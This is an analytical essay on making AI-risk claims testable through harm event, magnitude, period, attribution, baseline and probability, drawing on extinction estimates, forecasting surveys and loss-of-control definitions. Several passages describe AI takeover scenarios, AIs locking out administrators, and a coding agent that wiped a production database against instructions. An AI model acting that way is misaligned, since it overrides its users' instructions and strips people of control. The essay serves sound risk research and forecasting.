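# Harm, Magnitude and Counterfactual Baseline in Claims about AI Risk

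## What a claim about AI risk must state before it can be tested

A claim about AI risk is a claim that artificial intelligence may cause some harm, from the loss of a job to the death of every human being. AI companies and governments rely on such claims when they decide which models to release and which laws to pass. People who argue over a claim often have different harms in mind, or different magnitudes of the same harm. They may also assume different counterfactual baselines. The baseline is the world without the AI system or development in question, with which one compares the actual or forecast world. Nobody can check the claim against events until the speaker specifies the harm, its magnitude and the baseline.

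### A statement from September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Two colleagues backed Coxon in public, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes them. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue what people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" that could come in the next few years, but gave no probability.

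Hubinger's claim was fairly exact for a claim about AI risk. The victims would be every human, so there is no dispute about how many deaths would count. The deadline falls around September 2036. The probability is above 10%, and "I personally think" marks it as one person's degree of belief. Marks left more open, and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked which outcomes are similarly bad to human extinction.

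Hubinger's version also leaves quite a lot unstated. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) keeps the word "could". Read literally, it gives the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is different from the chance that it does. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) drops "could", so the 10% applies to the deaths themselves, which is almost certainly what Hubinger meant. The ">" also gives only a lower bound, so someone who believes 11% and someone who believes 90% could both agree with the statement.

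A claim about AI risk must also state its conditions. Maxwell (2026), in *There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, changed "more than 10%" to "10%" and added "without proper safeguards", which makes it a different claim. If the chance of extinction is 10% without proper safeguards and zero with them, and there is a 50% chance of getting such safeguards, the overall chance is 5%, half the headline figure.

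Hubinger also left the cause open. Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* reports that, in the same exchange, Hubinger wrote that "the risk from present models is low" and that the worry was superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, arising once AI builds smarter versions of itself. But GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not explain how people would die. Hubinger's post also doesn't specify whether AI would count as the killer if a terrorist group wiped out humanity with a virus it had designed with a chatbot's help, or how likely extinction by 2036 would be without AI.

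### The six elements

A claim that other people can test needs six things:

1. A harm event: the outcome the claim is about, described so that an observer could say whether it has happened.
2. A magnitude: the size of the harm on a stated scale, such as deaths, money lost or duration.
3. A period, with a first and a last day.
4. An attribution rule: the test for deciding whether AI caused or contributed to the harm.
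5. A counterfactual baseline.
6. A probability, with the conditions it assumes and some account of where it comes from.

Much of the public argument over "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI brings catastrophe, comes from leaving several of these out. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* lists how people's meanings vary: some count dystopian futures and others only extinction, some count only disasters before a date such as 2040, and some count only disasters due to misaligned AI. These meanings differ in harm event, period and attribution rule, so two people can both say "10%" and be making very different claims. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly says that a single extinction probability can be informative, provided that its time horizon, deployment assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear.

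The probability is the most contested of the six. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that people take a senior researcher's "10%" as an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a track record of predicting one. The number comes from prior belief and judgement. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, calls such estimates "a wild guess", as quoted by Scribner (2026) in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds no standard method behind them.

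Gold is right about where the number comes from. But the proposed remedy, warning people in words alone, seems worse than the problem. *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that "I'm optimistic" may mean a chance of doom below 1% to one speaker and below 20% to another, and a listener can't tell which from the words alone. A speaker can give the number and admit that it is a personal judgement not based on a data set.

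### Making a vague sentence checkable

No event would disprove the claim "AI could devastate the economy", because "could" is compatible with nothing happening and the claim has no date. Making it testable takes six changes, illustrated here with invented figures.

1. Name the harm event: "Unemployment in the United States will rise sharply." Anyone can look up unemployment, though "sharply" still invites a quarrel.
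2. Give a magnitude: "The US unemployment rate will stand at 10% or more for six months in a row." The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the rate every month. Adding "seasonally adjusted, as first published" heads off a dispute about later revisions.
3. Set the period: all six months must fall between January 2027 and December 2031.
4. Add an attribution rule, since a banking crisis or a pandemic could produce the same figure. For instance: at least half of the net fall in employment since December 2026 must be in occupations on a named list of AI-exposed jobs that came out before 2027. This is crude (a banking crisis might hit office jobs on the list too), but two people applying it will get the same answer.
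5. Fix the baseline: the rate must also be at least four percentage points above the Congressional Budget Office's last projection from before January 2027 for the same months. Nobody can observe the United States without AI, so a published projection stands in for it. The projection may already include some effect of AI, in which case it is a baseline of less AI than expected, and the speaker should admit that.
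6. State the probability: "I put the chance of all this at 5%."

Two people checking the official tables would now agree on whether the event had happened. They might still disagree about whether 5% was a good estimate, because one outcome cannot settle that. Judging a forecaster's probabilities requires many forecasts, to check whether events rated at 5% happen about one time in twenty.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. If unemployment stays low through 2031, the event it describes has not happened, but AI may still have devastated the economy in some other way, such as by lowering wages or causing a crash in share prices. Someone whose real worry was one of those outcomes would need to write a separate claim about it.

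### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers have long distinguished between a hazard, a hazardous situation and a harm, which the debate about AI often conflates. The British product-safety regulator OPSS defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm". *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) gives an example from ISO 12100, the international standard for machine safety, in which a hot surface is the hazard, a person coming within reach of it is the hazardous situation, and the burn is the harm. In AI, a model that can help design a virus is a hazard, a group with a laboratory and bad intentions gaining access to it is a hazardous situation, and the resulting deaths are the harm. Evidence for one of these does not by itself establish the next.

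Definitions of "hazard" vary slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety cases for advanced AI, uses "hazardous event" for the event and reserves "hazard" for the source. The narrower definition is more useful for testing, because a source can exist for years without any event.

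The word "AI" also presents a difficulty. Benthall observes that if the feared cause of extinction is an engineered virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and AI matters because it makes the virus cheaper to produce or more likely. A narrower description of the AI does not remove the difficulty. Benthall takes up one proposal, "long-horizon, dangerously equipped unsupervised LLM-powered agents" (LLM means large language model), and asks how long the horizon must be and how dangerously the agents must be equipped.

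Harm also has a standard definition, in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards. Electropedia's *harm* (2013) gives the 1999 edition's wording, which covers physical injury or damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment. The 2014 edition, which IADC Lexicon's *Harm* reproduces, drops the word "physical". Neither wording plainly covers a lost salary or a rigged election, so a claim about the risk of either has to name it as a harm event.

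Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives this definition from the AI Act, and Bengio and colleagues use nearly the same words. A claim about AI risk must therefore include both, as Hubinger's did, rather than only a probability or only a terrible outcome.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total probability, or expected amount, of harm, including harm that would have happened without the AI system. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the system and the risk under a chosen baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as how far releasing a model "counterfactually increases risk" beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose, which makes those models and technologies the baseline. Choosing a different baseline can change the estimate of marginal risk.

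Two formulas express the comparison:

Risk difference = P(harm with AI) − P(harm under the baseline)

Risk ratio = P(harm with AI) ÷ P(harm under the baseline)

Suppose the yearly chance of some attack is 1% under the baseline and 2% with AI. The risk difference is one percentage point and the risk ratio is 2, so one newspaper can correctly report that AI adds one percentage point of risk while another correctly reports that AI doubles the risk. A reader needs both figures, as a few invented cases show. In each case, the attack would kill a million people.

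| Chance under the baseline | Chance with AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Extra expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2 | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.001 points | 2 | 10 |
| 50% | 51% | 1 point | 1.02 | 10,000 |

With only the ratio, a reader cannot tell the 10,000 deaths in the top row from the 10 in the row below. The ratio is also undefined when the baseline probability is zero, and very large and unstable when that probability is tiny. If the reader has only the difference, a doubling looks the same as a change of one part in fifty.

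That weakness matters for claims about extinction. If the chance of extinction by 2036 were 0.1% without AI (again an invented figure) and 10% with AI, the ratio would be 100. If the baseline guess were 0.01% instead, the ratio would rise to 1,000, while the difference would rise only from 9.9 to 9.99 percentage points. Absolute and marginal risk are nearly equal for an outcome this rare without AI, but they can differ greatly for recessions, cyberattacks and other harms that also happen without it.

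Even when the harm is extinction, the baseline can matter because of timing. Benthall supposes that a supervirus is feasible, so people without AI might invent it anyway, somewhat later. Suppose it would arrive in 2035 with AI and in 2038 without. The risk difference is then the whole catastrophe for a claim with a 2036 deadline and zero for one with a 2040 deadline, even though the virus and AI's contribution are the same in both.

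### False, untestable, or testable only through earlier signs

People arguing about AI risk can easily confuse false claims with untestable ones. "AI will kill all humans by the end of 2025" is false because people are still alive. "AI could one day devastate the economy" is untestable, since no observation on any date would count against it. According to the reconstruction in *Why They Disagree* (2025), the investor Marc Andreessen holds that warnings of AI extinction lack testable hypotheses and are therefore speculation, not science. This criticism applies to undated warnings but not to "AI will kill all humans by September 2036", which would be false if anyone were alive the following month.

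Nobody can confirm a prediction of human extinction, because if it comes true there is no one left to record it. Every human who ever checks will find that extinction has not happened. The prediction is still meaningful, because it describes a definite state of the world, one with no living humans, that either comes about or does not. People cannot confirm their own deaths either, yet they write wills and buy life insurance. But the usual way of rewarding accurate forecasts fails when only survival can be confirmed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) repeats a caveat that forecasters on Metaculus, a website where they earn points, can safely predict survival because "points won't matter if everybody dies".

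Hubinger's claim is harder to test than a prediction that extinction will happen, because survival would not refute it. Someone who puts extinction at 10% gives survival a 90% chance. A sceptic might put extinction at 0.1%. If humanity is alive in September 2036, the sceptic will have given that outcome a probability of 0.999 and Hubinger (at exactly 10%) 0.9. Someone who initially trusted both equally should then favour the sceptic by only 53 to 47. Weather forecasters face the same problem with any single day, but their forecasts can be checked over thousands of days.

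Extinction cannot be the endpoint of an experiment, so Sienicki and Sienicki propose measuring narrower probabilities at earlier stages: that overseers detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, that intervention works once they have, and that essential functions recover after a specified disruption. Suppose trials found that overseers detected the behaviour in time in 90% of cases and intervened successfully in 80% of those. They would then stop 72% of the dangerous behaviour, and 28% would get through. If later trials put the two figures at 99% and 95%, about 6% would get through, and anyone whose extinction estimate rested on the earlier figures should lower it.

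How much evidence from present systems and local incidents tells us about catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement. Results from present systems may not carry over to more capable ones, as Sienicki and Sienicki warn, and recovery from a local incident does not measure recovery from the collapse of a civilisation. They add that survivors could see that civilisation had collapsed, or that humanity had lost control of its future, but could not prove the loss permanent however long they waited.

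## What counts as the harm

A broad description of a harm event, such as "humanity loses its future", covers the outcomes people fear, but observers could disagree about whether it has happened. They could agree on whether "the world's population falls below one million" has happened, but that narrower description leaves out some of the feared outcomes. A badly chosen definition can also include events that nobody fears, such as a chatbot ignoring a word limit if loss of control means any failure to follow instructions.

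### Existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 to cover outcomes that would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord later defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions include more than extinction. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would qualify even if the population doubled, because people would have lost the chance of a better future.

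The two definitions differ on AI systems that replace humanity. Such systems would arguably be intelligent life that began on Earth, so under Bostrom's definition it matters whether their future would be worth having. Under Ord's, it matters whether "humanity" includes them. Neither definition provides an observable test, and two people who agree on every fact about a future may still disagree about whether it fell short of humanity's potential.

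The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys and tournaments on future events, needed something firmer in 2023. It had asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to work through their disagreement over the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. For that study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", and collapse meant that at least one of these conditions began before 2100:

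- World GDP stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years without a break.
- The human population stays below one million for at least a million years without a break.

World GDP in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so the economic condition requires a fall of about 99%. $1 trillion shared among eight billion people is $125 each per year. The population condition would leave fewer than one person for every 8,000 alive today.

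These numbers define the event precisely, but nobody who made a forecast in 2023 will live to see whether the economy stays tiny for a million years. A civilisation that recovered after 900,000 years would not count as having collapsed. The definition does at least mean that a sceptic and a worried expert who give different probabilities are disagreeing about the same outcome.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to the institute's definition, estimating that it covers only about a quarter of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI takeover. Greenblatt expects a typical takeover to come with a massively expanding economy, and expects whoever is in power to keep some humans around. Someone who agreed and put the chance of existential catastrophe from takeover at 40% would have to answer the institute's question with 10%.

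Greenblatt describes several takeovers that the definition would miss. AIs might kill hundreds of millions of people while seizing power, then leave the survivors a billionth of all resources, which would still support an enormous population. They might gain control of a powerful country through politics and trade, and never find it useful to kill large numbers of people. Or they might kill nearly everyone, keep some people frozen and restore a human population later. Greenblatt counts all of these as existential catastrophes because humans would lose control over the future, but concedes that people may disagree about how bad the peaceful takeover is.

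The researchers accepted much of this. They replied that they had first wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but after interviewing experts they could not write satisfactory resolution criteria (the rules for later judging a forecast true or false) for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the destruction of long-term potential. Their worried advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

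They had also tried a separate question about takeover, which asked when AI would have displaced humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. Greenblatt asked whether that would include people who chose to follow good advice from AI. The authors agreed that it would, and that the question was highly imperfect.

Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. The authors thought this a helpful direction because it addresses power directly. The test would still need work, because a nuclear-armed government could easily kill millions of foreigners, and nobody calls that ability a takeover of the world. Greenblatt would therefore add a condition about whether the people who handed over power, if anyone did, would regret it afterwards. An observer would also have to establish, before the AIs had acted, what they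 could do.

The choice of outcome can change forecasts a good deal. The sceptics' median forecast was 0.12% for existential catastrophe, but 1% when the institute asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years.

### Loss of control

Greenblatt's peaceful takeover would be a loss of control without a collapse. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared how lawmakers and expert panels have tried to define loss of control itself. Two of the definitions came out of long consultations. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in the 2025 International AI Safety Report requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

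The word "reliably" makes the European definition very wide. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that wiped a production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. Its users could not reliably direct it, so on a literal reading of the definition they had lost control. They regained control easily, so the event does not count as loss of control under the Safety Report's test.

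Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters of the Code meant to include such mishaps, because the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market. They are probably right, but a reader has to consult another part of the Code to see this. A US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has the same problem, because its list of ways to lose control includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming".

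Stix and colleagues propose degrees of loss of control in place of a single line. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then placed each scenario on two scales: severity, which reflects how many people suffer and how badly, and persistence, which reflects how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun. This gave them three categories:

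- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a US government risk assessment.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict, and all four strict ones ended in extinction. No scenario fell into the lowest category, so the authors conclude that "loss of control" should not refer to mishaps with current systems.

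The categories are useful, but the measurement behind them is weaker than the two scales, severity and persistence, suggest. Stix and colleagues found it too difficult to compute a separate figure for persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both. Every scenario therefore scores the same on both scales, and the chart's second axis adds no information. A dollar estimate also doesn't capture a takeover in which humans permanently lose power while the economy booms. The study excludes human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature, although this is the outcome closest to the ordinary meaning of "losing control".

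Four cases show how far the definitions diverge.

| Event | EU Code, read literally | Safety Report, 2025 edition | Apollo Research's degrees | Forecasting Research Institute's existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent wipes a database against instructions | Loss of control | No | Deviation | No |
| An AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and people slowly win it back | Loss of control | Loss of control | Bounded | No |
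| AIs take over for good while the economy grows and billions of people live on | Loss of control | Loss of control | Out of scope | No |
| Terrorists kill everyone with a virus they designed with a chatbot's help | No | No | No | Yes |

Humanity could die out while people were still in full control of their AI systems, as in the bottom row. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", in which nobody can say on what date it happened. A claim with a deadline would then need some visible sign to stand in for the event, such as a failed attempt to shut a system down.

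News reports sometimes merge these outcomes. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term and added that "most people could die". Semafor reported this under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Yet people could lose control of AI without mass death, and even the death of most people would not necessarily lead to extinction. Christiano himself gave different outcomes different probabilities in 2023, putting the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50% and the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%.

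### Harms without a natural unit

Some harms, such as deaths and financial losses, can be counted. The AI Harm Framework, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published in 2023, separates tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm is observable, verifiable and definitive, like an injury, a wrecked car or a financial loss. Intangible harm either cannot be observed directly or has no material or physical effect, like a breach of privacy or damage to democratic norms.

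Whether a harm is tangible or intangible depends on how people can establish it, and has little to do with how serious it is. A $50 fraud is tangible, whereas the end of free elections in a large country is mostly intangible. Some harms have both tangible and intangible parts. If a hiring program rejects someone because of their race, the lost salary is tangible and the unfair treatment is intangible. An analyst who counts only the salary will get a firm number but leave out the larger part of the wrong.

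Forecasters can make an intangible harm checkable by using an existing third-party measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) does this for democratic collapse, using the Economist Intelligence Unit's (EIU) Democracy Index. The EIU scores countries from 0 to 10 using 60 indicators on matters such as elections, civil liberties and the functioning of government. Countries scoring above 8 are full democracies, those above 6 are flawed democracies, those above 4 are hybrid regimes, and the rest are authoritarian. The institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be in the authoritarian group by 2040. China and Russia are the only two in that group now.

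The median AI expert expected the number to stay at roughly two. Assuming rapid AI progress, however, the median expert gave about a 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more. Anyone can check the count in the 2040 edition of the index, which makes it much easier to settle than whether democracy has "collapsed".

But the count misses any decline that doesn't cross the line at 4. If all eight of the other countries fell from 8.1 to 4.1, most people would call that a collapse of democracy, but the count would still be two. If a single country slipped from 4.1 to 3.9, the count would rise, although little had changed. Forecasters who expected higher counts wrote that rapid AI progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. A government could use all of these tools heavily without its country crossing the line.

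The choice of countries matters too. The eight are the democracies among the ten largest economies, though the Forecasting Research Institute describes them as the world's "largest democracies". The list includes Canada and leaves out Brazil, which has about five times as many people. If the EIU's analysts updated the list of top economies in 2040, the count could also rise because an authoritarian country's economy had grown into the top ten, even if no democracy had failed.

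The index depends on judgement, since analysts decide how free an election was. It also measures the institutions of human government, so the score might stay high for some time if elections continued on schedule while AI systems made every important decision, as in Greenblatt's scenario of a captured country. Forecasting the average score of a fixed list of countries would solve the problem of the cut-off at 4, and a second index would reduce the dependence on one set of analysts, but neither change would help with a form of power that no index yet measures.

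### Anthropic's plain meaning

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" broadly for the gravest harms that advanced AI might do, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". In a note, the company says it uses the term "in its plain meaning rather than adopting any specific statutory definition". Where a law such as California's SB 53 sets numerical thresholds, Anthropic covers them in separate compliance documents.

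There are decent reasons for this broad wording. A company that organised its precautions around one statute's number might neglect a disaster that fell just below it, or a kind of disaster the legislators had not listed. Legislatures can also choose different numbers and later change them. The broad wording also covers harms without a natural unit. For example, a worldwide collapse of democratic government would surely destabilise global systems, even if nobody died.

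The term causes problems when a commitment depends on it. For example, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause "catastrophic harm". Anthropic and a critic could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether such an argument succeeds, because they have different harms in mind. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the policy specifies events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, but for known kinds it refers only to "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

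Anthropic has already had to clarify one loose term in the policy. Version 3.0 set a threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, so Anthropic (2026) specified the rate of progress in version 3.1, about five weeks later. The current text adds an example in which the normal rate is a ninefold improvement in a year, so double the rate means an 81-fold improvement. Doubling researchers' productivity might produce far less.

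Loose wording in company frameworks can also carry over into law. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, such frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. California's legislators did add their own numbers.

The plain meaning of "catastrophe" seems good enough to describe what the policy is about, but not to decide whether the company has met it. Each commitment that mentions catastrophe could have its own standard, as the one on new weapons does, without narrowing the policy as a whole.

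### What Amodei's 25% refers to

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave one of the most quoted numbers in the debate at a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025. Asked for his p(doom), he replied, "I really hate that term," according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He did not attach a harm event or date to either figure. The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for outcomes in between, so he was probably speaking loosely.

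The meaning began to shift in that article, which explains p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". Windows Central then wrote of "a 25 percent chance of AI dooming us all". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* more carefully took the phrase to include threats to societal systems and serious misuse of AI as well as existential risks.

A year later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted Amodei correctly, but used the quote alongside Geoffrey Hinton's estimate for human extinction as evidence that Evan Hubinger's fear of extinction was not new. Other versions changed the number or the conditions. Scribner gave a 10%–25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome". A machine-written summary, OECD's *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities* (2026), gives the same range for "catastrophic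 harm" and adds the condition "if not properly regulated".

Before the 25% figure, Amodei gave a range of 10 to 25 percent in a podcast interview for the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. That need not mean that everyone dies, but the Daily Mail reported it as the chance of AI "destroying humanity", and The Blaze repeated the report in 2023.

None of these reports uses the word "extinction" for the 25% itself, but a reader who sees "dooming us all", or finds the figure in a list of extinction estimates, will probably read it as a chance of extinction. Greenblatt guesses that extinction is perhaps one-fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. If that ratio applied here, a 25% chance of things going really badly would include a 5% chance of extinction. A reader who compared Amodei's 25% with Hubinger's "more than 10%" would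 then conclude that Amodei was more worried about extinction, even though Hubinger's figure would be more than twice Amodei's implied 5%.

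## How large the harm must be

A cyberattack may cost one company $10,000 or a country $10 billion, and an engineered virus may kill ten people or ten million. Larger harms are less likely than smaller ones, so "how likely is an AI disaster?" has no single numerical answer until the person asking specifies how much harm counts as a disaster.

### One risk, many probabilities

The exceedance probability is the probability that harm reaches or passes a given magnitude within a given period. In symbols, it is P(X ≥ x), where X is the harm in that period and x is the given magnitude. Flood engineers use the same idea when they define a "hundred-year flood" as the water level that a river has a 1% chance of reaching or passing in any given year.

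An exceedance curve shows this probability for every magnitude. The horizontal axis is the number of deaths, from 50 to the whole of humanity, with each step ten times larger than the last. The height of the curve is the probability of at least that many deaths by 2050. The curve can be flat in places, but it never rises as the number of deaths increases, because any disaster that kills a million people also kills at least 50.

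The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides forecasts for two sizes of harm. In the May–June 2026 wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 70%, and the general public gave 35%. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

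The curve therefore falls from about 62% at its left end to 2% at roughly 800 million deaths. An expert who held both views would have to put the chance of a million deaths between those two figures. A newspaper could correctly report either that experts think a serious AI disaster is more likely than not or that they give an AI catastrophe a 2% chance.

This sketch simplifies the real curve. The 62% includes events that cost $100 billion and kill nobody, so the chance of an event that kills 50 people may be lower. The median answers to the two questions may also have come from different people.

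The probability of a given harm also depends on the deadline. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happens, will come by 2031, and an even chance that it will come by 2035. Multiplying these by the event's 62% probability gives roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts gave a 2% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050, and a 0.3% chance by 2030.

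Changing only the dollar amount in a harm threshold may change a forecast considerably. In early 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* gave an 80% chance to an event with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. LEAP's forecast for nearly the same deadline was 16%, even though Metaculus required twice as many deaths. The most likely reason is that Metaculus required only a hundredth as much financial damage, though the forecasters and the wording also differed.

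### Why one panel gave 21.5% and another 0.3%

In June 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported much more alarming numbers from a Delphi study of 272 AI experts. In this kind of study, specialists answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's answers and reasons. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years.

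The Delphi experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, followed by 21.0% for cyberattacks and weapons. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind by 2030 at 0.3%, about one-seventieth of the highest Delphi estimate for a single risk.

Most of this gap probably comes from the two surveys' different definitions of a catastrophe. LEAP's definition requires about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's requires one million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. The severity scale describes that level of loss as "economic collapse", but $100 billion is about a thousandth of annual world output.

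It is also unclear whether the $100 billion had to come from a single event. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If an expert added up losses over the five years, AI would have to raise the cost of cybercrime by only 4%, or $20 billion a year, for the total to reach the catastrophic level.

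LEAP also asked about a smaller harm, 50 deaths or $100 billion in costs, and the median expert gave it about a 16% chance by 2031. That is about 50 times the median forecast for LEAP's larger harm, 0.3%. Any single event that meets the Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion also meets LEAP's smaller one, so consistent experts with LEAP's median views would give the Delphi threshold a probability between 0.3% and 16%.

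Some of the Delphi study's catastrophes require no deaths or financial loss, whereas LEAP's catastrophe question counts only deaths. The Delphi study's top level includes "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", a global loss of privacy, and a breakdown of trust in which people cannot tell what is true. This may explain why the concentration of power scored 18.0% and false information 12.8%.

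Saeri and colleagues also report means, whereas LEAP reports medians. If seven experts put a risk at 1% and three put it at 60%, the median is 1% and the mean is 18.7%, so a worried minority can produce a high mean. Saeri and colleagues say that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

The scenarios also differed. The headline Delphi figures assume that organisations and governments take no additional precautions against AI risks. When the experts instead assumed pragmatic and cost-effective precautions, their 21.5% estimate fell to 12%. LEAP's 0.3% estimate is not conditional on either assumption and lies between the panel's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress.

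Finally, the two panels contain different people. The Delphi experts specialised in AI risk, and some had nominated themselves. Each rated only the risks within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried, and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

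The answer format may also have pushed the figures up, since a single point out of 100 is already more than three times LEAP's 0.3%. Even with precautions, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, including the risk that AI works less well for some groups of people than for others. It is hard to see how such unequal performance could kill a million people within five years, although the scale also counts worldwide systemic oppression as a catastrophe.

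### The Delphi authors' own caveats

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions of each level on their scale might not be equivalent across kinds of harm. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, or imagined different routes to the same level.

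The financial scale also has a gap. "Severe" losses end at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones begin at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither category. The authors first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

They describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and call 10% a reference level for comparing risks. Small changes to the scale could move individual risks across that level and change the count of 18. They attribute the much lower figures from earlier forecasting tournaments (0.01% to 0.35% by 2030) partly to those tournaments' threshold of 800 million deaths.

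A reader also cannot combine the 18 figures into one, because the categories overlap (an AI-designed bioweapon fits both of the top two) and the authors did not ask about the combined probability. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but overlapping categories are not independent.

Press coverage did not keep all the caveats. The opening sentence of Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* gave a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", without mentioning that a financial loss with no deaths also counts. The article gave the full definition further down.

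The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar mistake in the post that gives LEAP's 0.3%. To show that forecasts of AI catastrophe "vary wildly", it compared LEAP's figures with Dario Amodei's 25%. It called his figure a chance of human extinction, but Amodei had not specified a harm event. Some of the variation therefore comes from comparing harms of different magnitudes.

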